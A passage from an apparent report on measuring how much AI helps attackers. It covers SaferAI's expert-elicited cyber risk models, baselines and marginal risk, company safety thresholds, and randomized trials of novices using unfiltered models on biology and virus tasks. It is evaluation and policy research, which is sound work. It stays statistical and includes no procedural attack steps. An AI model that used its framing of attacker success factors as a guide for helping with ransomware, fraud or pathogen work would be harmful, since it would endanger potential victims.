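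This is close to the older formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but the threat is now a number of attempts. Suppose that without AI, 100 gangs each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs £1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 2% × £1 million, or £10 million a year. Now suppose that with AI, 150 gangs each make 10 attempts a year and 3% succeed. The expected damage rises to 150 × 10 × 3% × £1 million, or £45 million.

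An official who looked only at the success rate, which rose by half, could miss that losses rose four and a half times, mostly because the number of attempts tripled. Murray and colleagues call a higher success rate "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attempts "volume uplift". They also looked for "target uplift", in which attackers move on to larger or better-defended victims.

To work out what AI adds, the researchers first estimated all four factors for attackers without useful AI. They took these baseline figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and an expert reviewed each set. The sources were often poor, since attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. As a check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. That is reassuring about large errors,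 but a single test does not show that the other nine figures were right.

### Asking experts for numbers

Nobody has direct data on how much a particular AI model would improve a gang's chances at each step, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists and record the uncertainty in them. Most versions descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback in between. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), such methods are standard in high-stakes fields, including nuclear regulation.

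SaferAI tied its questions to two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers chose a few tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They asked experts to imagine a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and estimate how likely a gang with it would be to complete a given step. They asked similar questions about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage. An analyst can use the answers to convert a new model's benchmark score into an estimate of risk.

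Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then discussed its answers, with help from people with strong forecasting records, and each expert answered again.

The benchmarks were a weak guide to some of the questions. Many experts found it hard to say what a model's skill at hacking puzzles meant for its ability to get a company to pay a ransom. Some thought a clever model would also be persuasive, while others doubted this because developers now train models so heavily on technical tasks.

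The work was also expensive. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, which cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. The nine therefore estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small firm. For the other eight, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

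The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with random values. In each run, the computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Using one expert per run keeps related opinions together, since someone who expects many more gangs may also expect them to be more successful. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

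### The nine scenarios

The researchers ended up with nine combinations of attacker, target and method. "Current" AI in their study means the best available in October 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with current AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (the largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
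| One to three criminals | Theft of login details for resale | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's online services with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Leading state-level team | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Higher |
| Leading state-level team | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Higher |
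| A leading state's top cyber unit | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers deliberately left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so this does not mean that AI makes seven-ninths of all cyberattacks worse. When they assumed a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimates rose well above those for current AI.

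Murray and colleagues found that the amateur fraudster gained most from AI, but they found no consistent support for officials' frequent claim that AI mainly helps unskilled attackers. No single factor explained the increases in every case. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would risk attracting the police. The AI model supplied nearly all of these estimates, so they are better treated as hypotheses than findings.

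The two falls look doubtful. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but a top intelligence unit that found AI unhelpful could stop using it. Murray and colleagues also identified a statistical cause. The AI model's ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates, some of which allowed for a small chance of very high values. Removing that chance lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

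Only the scenario of ransomware against a small firm had both human and simulated estimates. The two sets of estimates for the chance of completing each step differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. The AI model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed among themselves. Their average for total risk was above the range containing the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values was pulling it up.

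If the human experts were right, the other eight scenarios probably understate the danger. But the experts may equally have overestimated it. SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents, so nobody knows which group was more accurate.

Other assumptions probably made the estimates too high. The researchers assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard and that defenders would not improve. The results are also old for this field. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend.

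*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by GovAI, another research organisation, takes a similar approach to worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. It divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. In 2025 GovAI asked security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software. On that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A minister would still need to know how likely the assumption was, because if it had a 10% chance of being true, the expected increase would be only a tenth as large.

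### False precision

Critics of this kind of modelling worry that it turns guesses into figures that look like measurements. If each of the four factors behind the invented £45 million could be as low as half or as high as double its estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from about £3 million to £720 million. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, as a Monte Carlo simulation can show. But if all the experts have misjudged AI in the same way, their errors will not cancel, and the simulated range will be too narrow.

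Adding detail may make this worse. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that a very detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" when its data are poor. Using AI to make the estimates adds another problem, because the estimator is then the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

A reader named Fabien made a different objection in the comments on SaferAI's summary. He thought experts would do better if researchers described an AI model to them and asked directly for the likely yearly damage. He argued that experts estimating a total can allow for things the multiplication leaves out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack or companies spending more on defence once losses mount. If experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, he wrote, a fixed formula "just hides the massive uncertainty in an organizer-chosen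 model". Some studies do ask broad questions, such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts in 37 countries how severe various harms from AI would be over five years.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for an overall estimate may each be picturing a different attack. It cited some older research that favours splitting questions up, but conceded that this research might not apply to its own risk models and that it had not compared the two approaches. It hopes to use both. A comparison would be useful, and should probably come before anyone builds much larger risk models.

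Researchers could also try to include defenders' responses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes modeling attacks with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event depends on others. SaferAI also uses these networks, but the newer proposal includes defensive measures in them. Standard Bayesian networks still cannot represent attackers and defenders continually reacting to each other.

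The best reason to use numbers is that they expose assumptions that prose hides. Many assessments say that AI "lowers the barrier to entry" for cybercriminals. Few readers would disagree, but the phrase could mean more gangs, more attempts or a higher success rate. When SaferAI asked its experts about the number of gangs alone, they disagreed. Some said the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation was getting the organisers to accept you, and that one group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. AI does not help much with that. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old software, but some replied that victims take a threat seriously only from a name they know. Officials can look for evidence on each of these points, which is hard to do for the original phrase.

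Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, somebody has to explain why. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is harder to disprove, because people can disagree about what counts as significant.

SaferAI points to the history of nuclear safety. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that same year began with such minor events. The comparison helps only up to a point, because reactors, unlike criminal gangs, have known parts that engineers can test.

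These models seem worth building, mainly for what analysts learn before they calculate total yearly damage. Two models may give very different estimates of that total but the same answer on which defence would reduce it most, and that is enough for many decisions. It is not enough for setting a legal limit on risk, which depends on the total. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for any decision.

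There is even less reason to trust the totals for biological terrorism. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded flaws and break-ins, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason mostly about attacks that have never happened. SaferAI is now extending its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its experts will be able to say which step of a plot they think is hardest, but they will have few past cases to check their answers against.

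## What uplift means and what it is measured against

Uplift is the difference between attackers who have AI and the same attackers without it, which is the comparison SaferAI's experts made. Any claim about uplift is a comparison with five parts: an actor, a task, an AI system, a baseline and an outcome. The baseline is the tools, knowledge and help that the assessor assumes the actor has without that AI system. If somebody claims only that a model "gives terrorists uplift", readers have to guess most of these parts, and they may well guess differently.

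### One chatbot, six comparisons

A hypothetical fraudster with poor English emails British companies, posing as their suppliers, in the hope that they will pay false invoices. Using a dictionary and a search engine, the fraudster gets 2 replies for every 100 emails. A new chatbot raises that to 8. Each later row of this table changes only one part of the comparison.

| Part changed | New comparison | Successes per 100 without the chatbot | With it |
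|---|---|---|---|
| None | Poor English, dictionary and search engine, counting replies | 2 | 8 |
| Actor | The fraudster writes fluent English | 8 | 8 |
| Task | The fraudster phones the companies instead | 1 | 1 |
| AI | The chatbot has safeguards that make it refuse | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline | The fraudster already has last year's free chatbot | 8 | 8 |
| Outcome | The assessor counts payments, and the companies check with suppliers before paying | 0 | 0 |

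The chatbot quadruples the fraudster's success in the first row and makes no difference in the others. An assessor could therefore make it look harmless by testing it on fluent fraudsters, or dangerous by counting replies and nothing that happens after them. This is harder to do with a good threat model, which already specifies the actor, the target and the harm, but the assessor usually still has to choose the baseline separately.

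*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that the actor in some threat models is a group or a whole institution, although most studies will probably recruit college students. A model that teaches a student something useful may add nothing to a group if one of its members already knows it.

### Different kinds of uplift

A model's capability is what it can do regardless of who uses it, while uplift also depends on what the user could already do. AI companies mostly set their safety limits by capability, but Murray and colleagues object that capabilities are only the source of a risk. A capability test is better at ruling out uplift than at establishing it. A model that knows nothing about a task probably can't help anyone with it, but one that performs it perfectly may still be useless to the people most likely to attempt it.

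*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A novice who trusts a model's wrong answer may do worse than one with only a textbook.

An assessor can state uplift in relative or absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. If AI raised the yearly chance of some terrorist attack from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the relative uplift would be 200%, but the absolute uplift would be 2 in 100,000. If AI raised the success rate of a common fraud from 2% to 2.2%, the relative uplift would be 10%, but ten million attempts would produce 20,000 more victims. Whether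 the added terrorism risk is worse than the added fraud depends on how many people the attack would kill, which neither measure of uplift includes.

AI can also let a novice do something they couldn't do before, such as write working malicious software, or save an expert time, such as by cutting the same work from a week to a day. Assessors need a different measure for each. If they record only who finishes, they will find no uplift for experts, who finish anyway. If they record only hours, they have nothing to compare for novices who never finished without AI. The distinction also matters to security services, because new abilities create threats from people whom nobody was watching, while saved time mostly helps people who already have a record.

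Experts who save time may spend it on more attacks, so SaferAI distinguished a higher success rate from a larger number of attempts. The chatbot left the fluent fraudster's reply rate at 8%, but if it let the fraudster send 5,000 emails a day instead of 50, replies would rise from 4 a day to 400. An experiment that measured replies per hundred emails would show no uplift.

### Choosing a baseline

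Assessors could compare a new model with almost anything an attacker might otherwise use, and each choice answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A library | How much have digital tools of every kind added? | Hardly any attacker has only a library |
| A search engine | How much does the model add to the web? | Search engines now include AI |
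| The developer's previous model | How much has the latest version added? | It leaves out whatever the previous version added |
| An open-weight model already released | What can attackers do now that they could not do yesterday? | The baseline rises with every release |
| The tools of a fixed date, such as 2023 | How much has changed since then? | The comparison gets harder to reconstruct each year |

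*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the search engine as the typical baseline in studies of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This baseline made sense when a search returned only a list of web pages, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that AI has written some of the pages they find. People in the group without AI may also use a commercial chatbot at home between sessions. Either way, that group gets some help from AI, so the study is likely to underestimate uplift.

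Developers do not agree on a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. Some do not clearly state which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of company policies, recommends that developers at least state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

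### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at the baseline, while absolute risk is the total risk with the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made an early case for looking at marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Responding to fears about open-weight models, they asked what these models added to the danger from closed models, web searches and other existing technology.

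"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing the risks of open models. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper checks seven earlier studies against these steps and finds six incomplete. According to the paper, this does not make the studies wrong, but they had not shown on their own that open models increased the risk.

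The method does not always show that open models add little risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged their marginal risk low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and the developer could not take the model back.

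Kapoor and colleagues' judgement on security flaws needed revisiting sooner than their method did. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. By the autumn of 2026 attackers in Britain were running AI agents on cheap open models. Those attackers were mostly exploiting old weaknesses, so this does not refute the original judgement, but the evidence needs to be checked again before anyone repeats it. Kapoor and colleagues had written that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

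Later writers have kept the idea but criticized how people apply it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline. A comparison at release also can't settle how much harm an open model will do, because other people can train it further and weaken its protections.

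### How the total can grow while each model looks harmless

The more serious objection is to baselines that rise with each new model. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year without AI, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.2. A company that holds back only models that raise the chance by more than a quarter over what existing models already allow would release every one of them. After ten models, the chance would be about 6%. If the company had compared each model with the original 1% instead, it would have noticed by the fourth model that the chance had doubled.

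The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), compares it to the frog that does not notice the water heating up. The brief also describes a faster version, in which one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards and all the others can then use that model as their baseline and weaken their own safeguards at once. At least six companies had published policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

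A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An open-weight release therefore has a permanent effect on the baseline for measuring uplift. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each open release against the one before.

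A moving baseline can also leave no one responsible. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that its model added nothing to what the other already offered. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

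### For and against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, lets assessors make the same comparison every year and see total uplift grow. It also prevents a company from improving its results by comparing its model with a careless rival's.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers that would have to meet the standard, argues against measuring uplift from a fixed 2023 baseline. A company that held to a 2023 standard might fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to hold to it for long without rules that bind everyone. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper or criminals start selling better hacking tools, a comparison with 2023 will include those changes unless the assessor separates them out.

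A fixed baseline can also be a poor guide to how much a company would reduce risk by withholding one model. If attackers can already download something equally useful, withholding the new model may protect hardly anybody, even if it would help attackers much more than the tools available in 2023.

That argument depends on conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt. Attackers must know that the dangerous model exists, and many may know only the famous ones. They must be able to switch to it easily, which is harder if they have to run it on their own computers. The two models must also be no more useful together than apart, which seems unlikely if they have different strengths. Finally, a company must know how capable its competitor's model is, but when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether even its own model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

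*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that a company may behave recklessly if its baseline includes models it expects competitors to release, because it assumes they will be reckless too. Its competitors can reason the same way about the company.

Assessors probably need both kinds of baseline, for different decisions. A minister who wants to know how much AI has added to the danger of a terrorist attack needs a fixed baseline. An official deciding whether to ask a company to delay a particular model needs to know what attackers can already get. Anthropic used a similar combination as of mid-2025. It assessed models without their safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but allowed itself to reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Using the second kind of comparison to answer the minister's question is misleading, because a model can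 add little to what attackers can already get even when the danger is large.

### The argument that the information is already public

One common argument for low uplift is that a chatbot can only repeat what is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues used the example of language models that give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information, they noted, is available online. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

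1. The information an attacker needs is already public.
2. The attacker can find it without AI at little cost.
3. The model provides nothing except information.

If all three are true, AI does add little.

The first premise is true of much that is in textbooks. It is less true of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and seldom write down. A baker can feel when dough is ready, for example, but no recipe fully explains how. Laboratory work depends on a good deal of this kind of skill. A model that has learned mostly from text will also have trouble acquiring it. The first premise may therefore be false and the conclusion still true, because neither the internet nor the model supplies the skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* identifies the point where AI, people and equipment meet as a likely place for things to go wrong. Researchers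 would need experiments to find out how much tacit knowledge models have picked up from people discussing their mistakes online.

The second premise is mistaken because public information is not always easy to find. The useful facts may be scattered across hundreds of documents, some of them wrong, and a novice may not know which to believe. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to quantify the difference AI makes. An analyst estimates how long it would take to cause a given harm without AI and how many novices would be willing to spend that long, then repeats both estimates with AI. Suppose 10 people would spend 200 hours learning to commit some crime and 100 people would spend 20 hours. A model that cut the time needed from 200 hours to 20 would increase the number of potential criminals tenfold, even if it provided only public information.

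Nobody has good data on how long real criminals would persist. The time and effort of searching probably matter less to a committed terrorist, who may spend months on a plot, than to a fraudster looking for quick money. The time a model saves helps little if its answers are wrong and the novice cannot tell.

Troubleshooting is the main difficulty for the third premise. A web page gives everyone the same instructions, and when they fail the reader is stuck. With a model, the user can describe what happened, answer follow-up questions and get a suggested cause. Experienced people can offer the same help, but a would-be attacker who asks them risks being reported to the police. The model's advantage over a search engine may therefore be greatest after the first failure, and a test made up of factual questions would not measure that advantage. In a laboratory, the novice still has to notice what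 went wrong and describe it properly, whereas in hacking the model can often read the error message directly.

For AI agents the third premise is simply false, because an agent does part of the work.

Kapoor and colleagues also argued, more convincingly, that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. They cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet. If the main obstacle is something else, helping with information changes little. But an analyst has to show what the main obstacle is for each kind of attack.

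The argument that AI adds little risk by providing information that is already public is fairly persuasive when a chatbot gives textbook facts to someone who must then do difficult work by hand. It is weak for hacking and online fraud, because the AI can carry out many of the steps itself.

### How much is "material uplift"?

AI companies have written uplift into their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they will manage severe risks. In its framework, Amazon asks whether a model could give people "material" uplift beyond what they could get from published research or "existing tools", such as internet search. It applies this test to CBRN weapons and, in almost the same words, to cyberattacks. This test includes a baseline, but Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might include other companies' models, in which case the baseline would change as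 those models do. The word "material" does not specify how much uplift would count.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely set clear numerical thresholds for the signs of danger they monitor. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. On the criterion for numerical thresholds, eight companies scored 10% or less and none scored above 25%. Companies wrote of "meaningful uplift", for example, without specifying what would count as meaningful.

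One of OpenAI's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, specifies both an amount and a fixed baseline. The threshold is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework has become less exact. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration in research, but the September 2025 version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates".

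Under Meta's stricter wording, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this would exempt two equally dangerous models, because an attacker who couldn't use one could use the other.

The scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues did the review at SaferAI, which had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. They compared the companies' published promises with an ideal drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. What companies do in private may be better or worse than what they promise. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy they scored. These limits don't affect the point about "material", which readers can check by looking for a number in Amazon's definition.

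Companies have a reasonable excuse for being vague about uplift, since nobody has measured it for long and a badly chosen number could be worse than none. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit companies that are still learning. However, it makes outside scrutiny much harder. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had ignored "material" uplift if the company never defined the term.

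*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to define excessive uplift by a calculated threshold rather than an adjective. The researchers tested an unreleased model against ordinary internet access. They invited more than 7,000 people to take part and obtained 527 usable teams of non-specialists across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

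## Trials that measure uplift with human participants

The 527 teams were taking part in an uplift trial, which directly measures how much AI helps people, whereas SaferAI's experts had to estimate it. But trials are slow and expensive, and most of those published so far have been too small, or have used tasks that were too hard, to give a clear answer.

### How a trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot would help beginners pick locks. They recruit 100 adults who have never tried it and randomly assign 50 to have access to the chatbot and 50 to a control group without it. After a week, an examiner tests whether each person can open a standard lock. If 30 people with the chatbot succeed and only 15 without it do, the chatbot probably helped, because chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred trials.

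Random assignment justifies that conclusion. If people had chosen their own group, the most motivated might all have picked the chatbot, and nobody could have separated the chatbot's effect from the effect of motivation.

The control group can normally use the internet but not AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists breaches of that rule among the main threats to a trial, along with developers updating their models partway through.

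The examiner should not know who had the chatbot, a precaution known as blinding. Participants can always tell whether they have it, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those who have it may try harder because they expect to do well.

Researchers also have to choose a main outcome, ideally recording it in a public register before the trial starts so that they cannot later pick the most striking result. Completing a whole task is the outcome closest to the danger that worries governments, but few beginners manage it. Quiz scores provide plenty of data, but a high score may not mean that someone could complete the task.

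A trial needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed at the task. If power was low, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there is no effect.

### Why biology became the test case

A biological attack could kill far more people than most crimes, and officials have few past cases to learn from. Many officials also hoped that lack of expertise would stop most would-be attackers, but in early 2025 that began to look doubtful. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Developers had been using models' below-expert scores on biology tests to help rule out danger. They could no longer do so once models outscored experts, but the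 higher scores didn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could do laboratory work.

In the first trials, published in 2024, participants only had to write plans or answers. RAND, an American research organisation, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

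Both studies are out of date because the models they used are more than three years old. They also did not establish whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) described a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

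The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A computer assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their usual safety filters.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus, and three of them together represented the core of making a virus from scratch. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but no other teaching. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked.

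Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. To keep the assessors blind, two couriers collected everyone's samples and mixed the groups together before grading.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Hardly anybody did.

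| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, only those who attended regularly | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed, if AI made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

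On the main outcome, beginners with AI succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore about equally compatible with AI cutting beginners' chances of success by three quarters and with AI multiplying them by two and a half.

The other results mostly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

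Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 AI "did not substantially increase" beginners' completion of complex procedures but was associated with a modest benefit. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls this benefit a positive trend.

The evidence for a modest benefit is rather weak. The result for growing cells is significant only after excluding people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for their number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which 0.025 does not meet. The 21 steps out of 22 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a participant who gets far in a task counts towards every step along the way. The researchers also decided to combine the tasks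 only after seeing how few people had finished.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why the trial could not rule out a doubling

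The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling in beginners' success rate, so four successes with AI against five without it do not prove that AI had no effect. If AI had doubled a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks from 6.6% to 13.2%, on average about 5 of the 76 people without AI and 10 of the 77 with it would have succeeded. But with 5 successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the statistical test that Hong and colleagues used, so this typical result would have been reported as "no significant difference".

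Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size. The odds are the number of successes for each failure. At success rates as low as those in the trial, doubling the odds slightly less than doubles the success rate.

Before the trial, the researchers expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. They would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

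The trial was much more informative about large effects. Biologists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only 4 did. By the usual calculation, the true success rate for such beginners with mid-2025 AI was probably no higher than 13%. This gives officials a useful estimate of what share of amateurs could do this work after eight weeks, even though the relative uplift remains very uncertain.

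### Biology problems on a computer

Another trial published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, had a much more striking result. It gave beginners problems that they could solve entirely on a computer ("in silico"), in work that can serve good or harmful ends ("dual-use"). The company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio led the study.

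The study had two small groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with or without AI. The problems came from eight benchmarks, and the longest allowed 13 hours.

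Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and the two groups scored about the same. Much of AI's help on the other seven may have come from finding the right information.

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 for the accuracy of beginners with AI, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe these beginners as 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats that description, but the increase in accuracy was smaller. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. This is roughly three and a half times the original accuracy, which is still a large effect.

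Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three. On a virology test, for example, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and might have done better with more than the 15 to 30 minutes they had for each question. Beginners with AI still got most of the virology answers wrong, and beginners often could not tell when they were wrong. When those with AI said they were completely confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Someone that overconfident might follow wrong instructions for a dangerous task and get no further than if they had given up.

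The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners with access to AI scored 25%. The trial therefore measured how well the beginners used AI as much as what AI could do.

The study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. The ten people who answered the written questions switched between conditions in a fixed rather than random order. Each person also gave many answers, so the results are better evidence about those ten than about beginners in general. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. These problems seem unlikely to explain such a large effect, but they make its exact size doubtful.

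### Why the two trials point different ways

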